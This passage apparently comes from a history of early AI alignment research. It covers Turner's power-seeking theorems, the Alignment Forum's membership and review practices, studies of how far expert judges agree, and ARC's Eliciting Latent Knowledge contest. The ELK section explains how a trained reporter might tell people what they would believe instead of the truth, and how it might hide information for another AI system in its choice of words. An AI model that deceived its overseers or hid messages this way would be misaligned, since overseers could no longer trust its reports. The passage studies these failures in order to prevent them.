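Turner didn't change his position, and Ngo soon left the discussion to write up his arguments more generally. Turner later added that Ngo had been very right. He wrote that not listening had been a serious error that "made my work way less impactful". He still thinks the theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its own planning, but not about the best policy for a reward function.

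A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, partly met the objection. It starts by noting that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal, and extends the result to many other ways of making decisions. But by then Turner had spent years on the framework after someone had told him why its central assumption was wrong. He later rejected that assumption himself.

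### Turner's account of his mistakes

In *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) described a different problem, which was that he had relied too much on other people. He had wanted to be a researcher who knew a lot of science, like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris. He studied analysis, geometry and topology partly because he felt obliged to know as much as they did. Having a list of prerequisites also meant he always knew what to do next.

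Someone, apparently Shlegeris, replied that he felt kind of bad about this. He had studied science largely because he enjoyed it, and guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour. Soares, who had learned a lot of physics, had told him it hadn't helped much with his research. Turner had been trying to copy something that at least two of the people he looked up to didn't think was very important for the work.

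He had also decided early on to earn respect, since other people's feedback was at first a better guide than his own taste. He came to worry about votes on his posts and about leaving any opening for criticism. When he read something confusing by a high-status researcher, he skipped over it and assumed he had misunderstood.

In 2022 the researcher Quintin Pope brought Turner a new theory of alignment based on how people form their values. After a few days Turner noticed that he expected Pope to be broadly right, but hadn't let himself think so because it didn't seem sceptical enough. He gave the theory about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution, and decided that was enough to make it worth publicising, even with a 95% chance of looking a little silly. Earlier, he would have kept quiet until he could defend every part of it.

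This account is in tension with the reasons for his grant. Habryka had praised Turner's textbook reviews and thought he wasn't intimidated. Turner remembers studying partly out of insecurity, and said in the discussion of his retrospective that praise on LessWrong had reinforced his wish to be like other people. Both descriptions may be accurate, since he did start on hard problems early and a funder reading his posts couldn't see why he was studying topology. But a grantmaker who rewards a good process has to infer it from what applicants show in public, and an applicant who is anxious for respect will be especially careful about what they show.

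Turner didn't follow all the advice he got. In 2019 Daniel Filan, then a researcher at Berkeley, suggested that he draw a complete picture of the alignment problem and how its parts fit together. Turner didn't feel ready and kept proving theorems, which had clear boundaries and felt good to finish. He now thinks he should have done the exercise anyway, and should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier.

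Turner called attainable utility preservation "pointless" for aligning very advanced AI. Nobody knows how to turn a reward function into motives that reliably last in a trained system, and he thought anyone who did know could do much better than build a cautious agent. He also expected the method's penalty to make a system less competitive, and perhaps unable to do anything important. One reader disagreed, saying the method was useful even if it didn't solve every problem.

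Turner imagined a future historian writing that alignment might not have been solved without the power-seeking theorems, and found this implausible. A researcher who had also worked on impact measures, and who seems to have worked at DeepMind, found it plausible because people might build on the theorems to design systems without an incentive to seek power. The researcher had also often sent machine learning colleagues to the paper, since a formal conference paper persuaded them better than older, informal arguments. This is real evidence that the paper helped to explain a worry, but colleagues could be persuaded by it even if Ngo was right about its central assumption.

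### When a beginner should defer

Another reader thought Turner was being too hard on himself and that his supposed mistakes looked like a normal doctorate. Students catch up with people who know more, build credibility by arguing carefully, and later stake some of it on a risky idea, as Turner had with Pope's. The reader argued that a beginner who is confused by an expert is usually the one in error, but that researchers become more likely to be right with experience and should gradually defer less.

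To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose experts are wrong in 5% of the passages a student reads, and the student is confused by 90% of the wrong passages but also by 30% of the correct ones. When the student is confused, the chance that the expert is wrong is (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.30), or about 14%, so the student is right to defer. If a few years later the student is still confused by 90% of the wrong passages but by only 3% of the correct ones, the chance rises to 61% and the student should no longer defer.

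The argument depends on how often the experts are wrong. An error rate of 5% might be reasonable in a field where experiments or agreed proofs have removed many errors. If experts in early alignment theory were wrong 30% of the time, the chance that a confused beginner had found a mistake would be 56%. Nobody knows the true rate, because the field had few ways to measure it. Even at the 5% rate, where the chance is 14%, a beginner should ask, since the question takes a few minutes and either answer is useful. The habit Turner describes, of silently passing over the confusing part, is therefore a bad one at either error rate.

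When a different commenter defended his decision to learn so much, Turner replied that his actions hadn't been wrong, but his reasons had. He thought that each time studying to impress people earned him praise, he became more likely to choose his next project for the same reason. This is plausible, but the evidence is his memory of his motives. The exchange with Ngo is better documented, and there he erred in the other direction. In both cases he lacked a way to tell which criticism deserved a change of plan.

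### People who left

Turner went on to a postdoctoral position at CHAI, but Richard Möhn left AI alignment after four years. Möhn (2020) explains in *I'm leaving AI alignment* that he began as a research student in Kagoshima, Japan, experimenting with interrupting systems that learn by trial and error. He later worked mostly on programming projects, so he was less of a theorist than Turner, but he depended on the same small group of funders. Christiano paid for nine months of his work between January 2019 and January 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund and another fund then turned him down.

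Möhn gave two main reasons. His results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and he hadn't built strong enough relationships with people who could have vouched for him to the funds. He lived far from other alignment researchers and, for family reasons, didn't want to move. A research camp in Toronto accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while he took part.

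He insisted that people had treated him well, and blamed his own choices. He had tried to get hired from the start when he should have learned the basics of machine learning, and had moved between topics without building on what he knew. He also described a problem that better planning wouldn't have fixed. He could tell whether software he wrote worked, whereas research "always leaves me full of doubt whether what I'm doing is useful". More feedback would have helped, but to get it he needed time and relationships, and therefore funding.

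The early contributor whose work led to MIRI's results on cooperating programs had left the institute for a different reason. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, he recalls becoming a research associate to work on the mathematics of decision theory. He found less of it than he had hoped, and the many emails about saving the world were overwhelming on top of his job at Google. He left the programme later that year but still loves the mathematics, so the field didn't lose him.

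Other newcomers started late and with modest aims. In the LessWrong discussion of *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a programmer recalled that he had expected only to earn money to fund other people's research. In 2017, after writing about his own ideas, he decided he might have something to contribute himself, though he probably wouldn't be a star.

### Which costs have good evidence

Accounts like these can establish what happened to someone more easily than what would have happened under better arrangements.

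| Cost to newcomers | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Time on unwanted problems | Turner thinks he should have changed topic much earlier | How much time he lost, and whether better judges would have prevented it |
| Silence in place of criticism | A grantmaker said that funders usually gave little feedback | That newcomers repeated mistakes or gave up because of it |
| Deference | Turner's reply to Demski in 2018 and his own later account | That the field missed good ideas or kept errors for longer |
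| Dependence on personal access | Fund managers' stated reasons, and Möhn's account | That equally able applicants with fewer contacts lost out |
| Loss of good people | Möhn and others left | That they would have done valuable research |

The evidence is strongest for the role of personal access, because the people who made the decisions described it themselves. In the round that paid Turner, the Long-Term Future Fund also gave $30,000 each to three people doing independent work meant to clarify basic concepts. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended them, wrote that their directions were promising and that he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He had co-founded a company with one of them. MIRI's researchers were to assess the quality of their work. One reader of the fund's reports noticed that most of its independent safety researchers had little or no online presence,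 and named Turner as one of two exceptions.

Habryka made the same point about another applicant, who was leaving a job in AI forecasting. He thought it was cheaper to help someone people already trusted, because a similarly skilled outsider would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. Conversation is a sensible way to judge someone when no test of their work exists, and in a small field it is quick. But it favours people who live nearby or already know a grantmaker. Turner's public posts gave strangers something to assess, which is probably one reason he did better than most outsiders.

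Even people inside an organisation got limited senior attention. Kwa recalls in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* that when he joined MIRI in September 2022, Soares spent one week in six talking with Kwa's team for about four hours a day. Assuming a five-day week, that averages a little over three hours a week for the whole team. Kwa joined after the period in question, and MIRI had years of experience in training people, so unpaid newcomers during that period probably got much less.

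Habryka wrote that funders in effective altruism tended to give little feedback to the organisations they supported or rejected, usually because they lacked time. He tried to correct this by writing long explanations of his grants. These helped readers understand how he thought, but rejected applicants could learn only indirectly what was wrong with their own proposals.

The number of good researchers the field lost is the hardest thing to estimate. Möhn left, but the funders who turned him down may have been right about his potential. He went on to coordinate applications for a later research camp, so he didn't stop helping altogether. Someone who posted an idea, got no reply and went back to another career is much less likely to have written about it. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize never listed the losing entries, so nobody can trace even those people systematically. The surviving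 accounts come mostly from people who succeeded or who left on good enough terms to write a farewell, so they may make the field look kinder than it was to the others.

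## Peer review on the Alignment Forum and how far expert judges agree

In most academic fields, a student without connections can still get criticism from experts by submitting a paper to a journal or conference. Alignment theorists mostly posted their work on forums, where nobody was obliged to read it. In 2021 and 2023, people tried to add something like peer review. How much this could have helped newcomers depends partly on how often expert judges agree, and researchers have measured such agreement only for related kinds of work.

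### Who could post

MIRI opened the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2015 for highly technical discussion. Non-members could submit links to work they had posted elsewhere, and the links became generally visible once members liked them. By 2018 the site was hard to maintain and awkward for new researchers to join, and it covered only one approach to alignment. The LessWrong team replaced it with the AI Alignment Forum, which had a wider scope and shared LessWrong's software and database.

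The Alignment Forum carries a selection of LessWrong's writing on alignment, and everything on it also appears on LessWrong. According to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, between 50 and 100 members could post without review in August 2021, and they could also promote other people's posts and comments from LessWrong to the forum. To become a member, a person needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and working on alignment professionally was not enough.

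The same page suggests that readers' ratings can serve as a kind of peer review. An author can learn from votes whether readers liked a post, but not which step of the argument failed. Theorists did have interested readers. When the organisers asked 34 early users what they wanted to read, new theory of the kind done at MIRI or CHAI scored 4.4 out of 5, slightly ahead of machine learning research at 4.2.

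In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, someone who handled applications describes how people became members in practice. Shortly before a day of blog writing at MIRI's summer programme, they had gone through a pile of old applications and approved three or four. A stranger's only realistic way in was to write good comments on LessWrong that members promoted. The other usual ways were to have a name the approver recognised from good alignment work, or to attend an event whose guests the organisers thought should be members.

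### The complaint about membership

In 2021 a doctoral student published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and had spent months writing a survey with summaries of 70 papers. The survey's co-author, Owen Shen, was already a forum member. The student applied for membership twice in 2020 and once more before the survey came out in April 2021, but never got a reply. Shen had to message a moderator he knew before the student learned that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators noticed them. The survey appeared on the forum under both names, but the student couldn't answer comments on it there.

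A moderator apologised and said the last problem was a software bug. The moderators had never intended to answer applications individually, and only looked at them when they next sent out invitations. The moderator compared membership to editing a journal, because members decide what others will see. Before the launch, nearly all the researchers the team consulted had said they wouldn't take part in an open forum, since most open forums are poor. The moderator also thought that explaining every decision about a post or comment would take two or three people full time.

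The comparison with editors is fair, since conferences don't let strangers join their committees either. But conferences normally give rejected authors some reasons. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the forum, and warned that a system that relied so much on trust could look like an "old boys' club".

The student then asked whether their record was good enough. The moderator said not yet, and wanted to see more highly relevant papers or really great references. The moderator also admitted to a possible blind spot about interpretability. Researchers in that area could publish in ordinary computer science venues, so the moderators hadn't followed their work as closely as work on agent foundations. The newcomer had conventional evidence of ability but did badly because the judges knew a different part of the field better.

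In August 2021, in response to the complaint, the forum began letting anyone submit a post directly. The moderators promised a decision within three days, with at least one sentence of explanation if they rejected the post. Meanwhile, it would appear on LessWrong, where the author could get comments immediately. A newcomer can't learn much from a one-sentence explanation, but it is better than none. The moderators also said they would consider whether members were already discussing the post. This criterion still favoured authors whom members knew by name.

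### Three volunteers write reviews

Also in 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret, in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, began reviewing posts to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. Shimi had noticed that he and many others mostly commented on posts close to their own research, or used a post as a starting point for their own ideas. A good academic reviewer has to address the whole paper, including the parts that don't interest them. The three planned to write thorough reviews, ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful, and eventually draft guidelines for an official process. The project was their own, though members of the LessWrong team supported it.

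The reviewers knew they tended to choose topics they were comfortable with, so they asked readers to nominate posts and give reasons. They would consider any research, including informal arguments about risks or timelines, but not podcast transcripts or lists of surveys.

Many of the nominations came from authors who wanted criticism of their own work. Three of them had problems that one careful reader could have solved. One had never received any feedback on a post. Another had proposed a method for choosing between approaches to alignment, and couldn't tell whether readers had ignored it because they disagreed or because they found it obvious. The third had co-written a post on why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, and people kept asking why the author thought it was promising.

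One author offered several posts and invited the reviewers to argue against them. The author wanted more than a check of the proofs, and would accept the objection that a result was true but useless or that it described the problem in the wrong way. A reader suggested reviewing the posts with the most votes, because a mistake in a popular post does more damage. That would be a good way to protect the field from errors, but it wouldn't help a newcomer whose post nobody had read.

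The first review covered a post by Daniel Kokotajlo about what AI developers could do with a trillion times more computing power. The reviewers first summarised the post to check that they had understood it, then judged its reasoning while accepting its assumptions. They next asked whether those assumptions made the post relevant to alignment, and finally suggested further work. This order suits theory well because an author can learn that the reasoning is sound even if the reviewer doubts the assumptions.

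They also reviewed a research agenda by Abram Demski, although one of them had wondered whether agendas were suitable for review. That reviewer thought only the research behind an agenda could be properly reviewed. But people often disagreed about which problems early alignment theory should work on, so a process that left out the choice of problem would have avoided the hardest part of reviewing the work.

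One reader worried that public criticism would upset some authors and discourage them from writing, and suggested asking their permission first. The reply was that anyone who posts research on an open forum should value a thoughtful review, but that it was probably a good idea to warn the author beforehand. The worry matters more for beginners than for established researchers, who have other work to point to if a review goes badly.

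The series ended after a few reviews and didn't lead to an official process. This is most likely because a thorough review takes days and volunteers gain little from writing one.

### The 2023 debate about formal review

Two years later, a member of the LessWrong team wrote in *Review AI Alignment posts* that they hadn't had time to build a proper review process for alignment. As a stopgap, they suggested using LessWrong's annual review, in which users write reviews of older posts and vote on which have lasting value. Many of the voters worked on alignment, and the software already existed. The team member had discussed the wish for more review with people including Buck Shlegeris and Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the power-seeking paper.

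Shah replied that he thought a lot of alignment writing was confused or stated points without arguing for them, but he didn't expect reviewers to understand the subject better than the authors did. He predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing instead of examining the details. Shlegeris agreed with him about the reviewers.

Someone suggested splitting each review into one part on the work's importance and one on its details. Shah answered that academic reviewers are supposed to assess both but spend most of their effort on the details. To judge importance, they usually check only that a paper addresses a problem their field already considers important and adds something new. Alignment reviewers couldn't rely on such a consensus. Shah thought it would be hard to find any work whose value was uncontroversial, except within a group of researchers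 who shared an approach. The review a newcomer received would therefore depend heavily on the reviewer's group.

Another commenter objected that reviewers don't have to be better than authors to catch their errors, because they make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers support the commenter, at least for mathematics. An outside reviewer found the gap in the proof of Lemma 7 even though its authors had spent much longer on the problem.

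Shah did give researchers feedback, but usually in private. He estimated that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. This is a good reason to keep feedback private, but it means people who already know him benefit most.

One participant wanted a journal with paid reviewers that would reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Existing venues considered four months a good turnaround. They also had few reviewers who knew alignment, and many alignment researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper they accepted. Some people thought alignment researchers already got enough criticism by sending drafts to colleagues. The participant doubted this, arguing that researchers probably ask for too little criticism from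 people who think differently, because it is uncomfortable to receive and takes effort to use. Someone else had talked to several people who planned to start a journal or conference and said none of them had done it.

The organisers of ILIAD, a conference on theoretical alignment, have since succeeded with one such plan. They published nine workshop papers from their 2024 meeting and opened submissions for a second issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* in 2025. They planned to pay reviewers and have them write an abstract for each paper. Requiring an abstract is sensible for difficult theory, because a reviewer who has to explain a result is more likely to notice having misread it.

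### How often safety researchers agree

Both sides in this debate were guessing about what reviewers would do. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some relevant evidence, though for empirical research. It tests whether AI models can judge research proposals. Since no experiment can quickly show which proposal is better, it treats the opinions of experienced researchers as the right answers, which required measuring how much those researchers agreed.

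Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 short proposals in answer to 45 questions. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of the researchers separately scored its three proposals from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

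| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% |

At first, the researchers agreed hardly more often than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't help overall, but it did help where a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which was less than a fifth of the comparisons.

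Baig and colleagues' final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher with strong confidence had scored the two proposals at least two points apart after discussion. The two proposals could be written for different questions, and no proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would choose the same proposal as the first researcher 77% of the time, or 83% of the time in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

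The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others did about as well as chance. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs written for different questions. On pairs written for the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the lowest model score, about 41%, isn't evidence of bad taste. But Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on other tasks had not obviously made models better at this one.

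A reader objected that the comparison between people and models was unfair because only the people had discussed their answers. One of the researchers behind the benchmark conceded that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their answers. Another reader calculated that each person spent only about ten minutes on a proposal. More time might have raised agreement, since Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the text and 9% to one person not knowing earlier work.

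### Why 77% is a flattering figure

The filtering makes sense for a benchmark, which needs questions with fairly clear answers, but it also removes most of the cases that judges find hard to decide. Of the 540 possible judgements comparing two proposals for the same question (45 questions, three pairs each, four researchers), only 18 ended up in the benchmark. A grantmaker can't discard the other 97%. For an ordinary pair of proposals, 53% is the better guide to how often two of these researchers would have agreed.

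The final figure also depends on how surplus pairs are removed. Removing them at random instead of by a fixed rule gave estimates between 70% and 82%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels and another 27, so the benchmark largely measures how often others share these two people's views. Baig and colleagues reduced this problem by checking those views against a wider group, but that group was still small and came from one fellowship programme and one research centre.

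None of these figures applies directly to alignment theory. The proposals described experiments that one or two people could run in about four months, in areas such as keeping an untrusted AI system under control. The judges worked in that kind of research and mostly had to decide which experiment they would learn more from. They didn't have to check a proof or decide whether a theory of idealised agents would ever apply to a real system.

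Theorists might agree more often than empirical researchers about whether a result is correct, but they probably agree less often about its value. Two mathematicians who read a proof carefully will usually agree on whether it works, though they may disagree about how hard it was, as the two reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* did. Even among the researchers in the benchmark study, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. An experiment can eventually settle some disagreements about how a technique will work, but Dewey and Soares had no experiment that would settle theirs. Nobody has run a study like the benchmark study on theoretical work.

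### What more judges would add

If one judge is unreliable, a funder can ask three and follow the majority. Suppose each judge independently matches the label with probability 0.77. The majority matches it if all three do, or if exactly two do:

0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 = 0.457 + 0.409 = 0.866, or about 87%.

Two more judges therefore add ten percentage points. But alignment researchers often learned from the same people and read the same forum, so their opinions weren't independent. Suppose that half the time all three judges repeat the view of one senior researcher, who is only as reliable as each of them. The majority then matches the label about 82% of the time (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.866), which is only half the gain.

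The gain is also small when each judge is close to guessing. If each judge matches the label 53% of the time, a majority of three would match it about 54% of the time, which would hardly justify two more reviews. If a shared mistake leaves each judge right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. In that case, adding judges from the same group makes the decision worse, and a funder would do better to look for someone with a different background.

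### Two committees at NeurIPS

Machine learning has benchmarks and thousands of experienced reviewers, but its conferences review papers inconsistently too. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same 166 papers, without either knowing which papers the other also had. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22 of the papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

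The committees agreed on 74% of the papers, and the safety researchers agreed on 77% of the filtered pairs of proposals. These rates aren't directly comparable because the committees were more likely to agree by chance. Both rejected most papers, with one accepting 44 and the other 43, and two committees accepting that many at random would agree about 61% of the time. The committees therefore achieved about 33% of the possible improvement over chance, (74 − 61) / (100 − 61). The safety researchers achieved 54% on the filtered pairs, (77 − 50) / (100 − 50), and only 6% before discussion and filtering.

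NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with a much larger sample of 882 papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed about 23% of them. Again, about half the list of accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review.

The people who judged early alignment theory should be judged more forgivingly, because they had less evidence to work with than NeurIPS reviewers. Even a well-run journal would probably have rejected some good papers and accepted some weak ones. An alignment theorist rejected by the main employer or by one of the few funders also had few other places to try, whereas a machine learning student can submit a rejected paper to another conference a few months later and get new reviewers.

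### Agreement and being right

High agreement doesn't show that judges are right. Suppose one of two proposals is better, and two judges each pick it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². If they agree 77% of the time, *q* could be about 0.87, but it could equally be about 0.13, because judges who are usually wrong also usually agree. Telling which requires evidence besides their opinions.

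Low agreement doesn't make judges useless. By the same formula, two judges who are each right 62% of the time will agree only 53% of the time. A funder who followed either one would still do noticeably better than by flipping a coin, though it would take many decisions with known outcomes to find this out.

Cortes and Lawrence had a partial check of this kind, because by 2021 they could count how often the papers from 2014 had been cited. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, since fashionable topics and well-known names also attract them, but they at least come from people who weren't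 on the committee.

In alignment theory, a paper can pass review and still rest on a bad assumption. NeurIPS made Turner's power-seeking paper a spotlight, but Turner later accepted Ngo's objection to its central assumption. A second committee could have accepted the paper just as enthusiastically, unless one of its members had raised the same objection.

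## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge contest and judging by counterexample

Paul Christiano had already helped to judge alignment theory by reviewing MIRI's results for Open Philanthropy and funding the AI Alignment Prize. By 2021 he was running the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new organisation that consisted of him and Mark Xu. They posed a single problem and rejected any proposed solution if someone could describe a plausible case in which it would fail. In early 2022 they offered strangers money for proposals, which they judged by the same test. This was the strongest attempt to make junior theoretical work checkable without experiments.

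### A diamond and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that operates the many traps and locks of a vault protecting a diamond. Its core is a predictor, a model that takes the start of a camera's video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video would look good to a person and carries them out.

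Some actions would look good on camera only because the video is misleading. For example, the system might let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow have worked out that this would happen. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report such facts.

An obvious approach is to add a second output, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would get all of these cases right. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the video would fool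 a person, and people can't label those cases correctly. If people mislabel any cases, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and his co-authors wanted a training method that would produce the direct translator no matter how the predictor represented the world. The method could use only slightly more computing power than training the system without it. They considered only plain questions with clear answers, so they didn't have to define agency, choose a decision theory or describe human values. A newcomer could therefore start without learning most earlier alignment theory.

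### Builder and breaker

Christiano had described his way of working earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*. He alternated between thinking of a method that might align an AI system and thinking of a plausible story in which it failed. For ELK, he and his colleagues described this as a game between a builder and a breaker, though one person can play both:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
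2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor and the people might each represent the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is impossible or contradicts itself. If that fails, the builder has to revise the strategy or drop it.

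The breaker doesn't have to show that the failure is likely. Christiano thought this made research faster, because it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to work out how it would behave in practice. He also feared that a method might work on today's systems but fail soon after AI systems surpassed people, leaving little time to find another.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy liked the approach for a related reason. In *Consider trying the ELK contest I am* (2022), he wrote that people working on alignment theory could easily spend years making "fake progress" because the field had no natural way to show whether an insight was important. In ARC's game, he wrote, they could expect to see proposals fail nearly every day.

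### A proposal and its counterexample

One proposal in the 2021 report relies on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the events first and the video that will show them last. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, but the human simulator cannot answer until the video has been computed. The builder therefore penalises a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads.

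Suppose the predictor runs in three stages that each use 10 units of computation. It computes what a thief does to the camera, then what happens to the diamond, and finally what the video shows. The direct translator needs two stages and uses 20 units, while the human simulator needs all three and uses 30. Both answer every training question correctly, so training should select the direct translator because it uses less computation.

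The breaker replies with a reporter that works like the direct translator, except that it also answers "yes" as soon as it can tell that a person will believe the diamond is safe. Suppose that in 5% of the training cases a thief secretly makes the camera show the diamond whatever happens, but then leaves without taking it. "Yes" is the correct answer in these cases, and the shortcut reporter reaches it in one stage, while the direct translator needs two. The shortcut reporter therefore uses an average of 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 19.5 units. Even if looking for the shortcut uses another 0.1 units, the total is below the direct translator's 20, so training selects the shortcut reporter. When a thief later tampers with the camera and does take the diamond, this reporter still answers "yes".

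The builder learns that the penalty defeats an ordinary human simulator but isn't enough, because what people will believe can sometimes be determined before the truth is. Anyone can check this argument, as with the coin example in the off-switch problem.

### The contest rules

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), listed the counterexamples found so far. ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived all of them. It offered $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered if the proposal seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could also win a prize for a new counterexample.

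Entrants did not have to solve the whole problem. Unlike the alignment prize, the contest showed them how far existing work had got. ARC encouraged basic questions and offered, if it had time, to tell people who emailed an outline whether their idea was likely to qualify. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish a counterexample that all later entries had to handle.

Karnofsky wrote that the contest was mostly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. But he warned that the report was dense and that most people would spend over half their time trying to understand the rules. When he read a draft, he asked why some very simple steps wouldn't solve the problem. The authors had assumed readers would see why, and added an explanation.

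Karnofsky later asked why developers couldn't train the predictor to think in human concepts. He was told that this might make it much less capable, so a competitor who didn't do it would have the better system. Proposals therefore had to keep the predictor competitive, and an outsider could easily have spent weeks on one that didn't. Karnofsky spent 20 to 30 hours on the problem, and his proposals would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. His result is encouraging evidence that someone outside technical research could do well, though few newcomers get to question a report's authors about a draft.

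### What 197 proposals produced

According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the contest received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of the proposals won a prize, worth $7,800 on average, and none won $50,000.

ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families and explained how each could fail. These were the families that earned prizes or honourable mentions:

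| Strategy | How it can fail | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the real state of the world | The reporter picks at random among stories that fit the video | Honourable mention |
| Penalise a reporter whose workings would help to predict what people believe | Training produces a human simulator too scrambled to be of any help | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI system | The reporter hides information for that system in invented details | Prize |
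| Require similar situations to get similar answers | Situations that look similar inside the predictor may be very different in reality | Prize |
| Penalise reading many parts of the predictor | Finding out what people will believe may take fewer parts than finding out the truth | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's information before the reporter sees it | The shortest summary may describe only what people would believe | Prize |
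| Alter the predictor so that one answer changes, then check that the others change sensibly | The reporter detects the alteration and makes up suitable answers | Prize |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A stronger predictor may start to work in a new way that is hard to translate | Prize |
| Let the predictor pass work to a model of human reasoning | It invents a false situation that gets the work done | Prize |

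The most popular strategy was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI system, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should help. But if the reporter can phrase each answer in eight ways, its choice of words can pass three bits of hidden information to the second system, whatever it says about the diamond. ARC gave only an honourable mention to proposals that failed this way.

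Some entrants limited the possible answers and checked them for consistency. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in facts that people couldn't check, such as what was happening on the far side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded the proposals prizes. Entrants could therefore earn more by making their proposals harder to defeat, even if the proposals still failed.

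This family accounts for 16 of the 29 people and teams in ARC's lists of prizewinners, counting Karnofsky twice because he appears under two strategies. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, and several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how similar they would be. It is impressive that outsiders reached the same ideas as specialists within weeks, but they had all read the same report, and its worked examples probably pushed them in the same direction.

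ARC did not publish how many winners were new to the field. Some clearly weren't. Abram Demski worked at MIRI, Ramana Kumar had co-written the theorem-prover paper, and John Maxwell had won money in the alignment prize. Finding new researchers was one of the contest's main aims, but without a count of newcomers, we can't tell from the results how well it did this.

### Who decides what is plausible

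Judging by counterexample still relies on someone's judgement about which failure stories to accept. Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he knew that a story was good enough to abandon a method, and Christiano answered that a story was "basically plausible until proven implausible". Christiano also called the statement of the alignment problem incredibly imprecise. He and his colleagues had no formal definition of what a model "knows", and wrote that until someone solved ELK, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment".

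ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the contest's two halves. Some entries failed because of a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as one on the list. ARC was unsure whether these entries deserved a prize. It expected that it had made mistakes but had no time to correct them.

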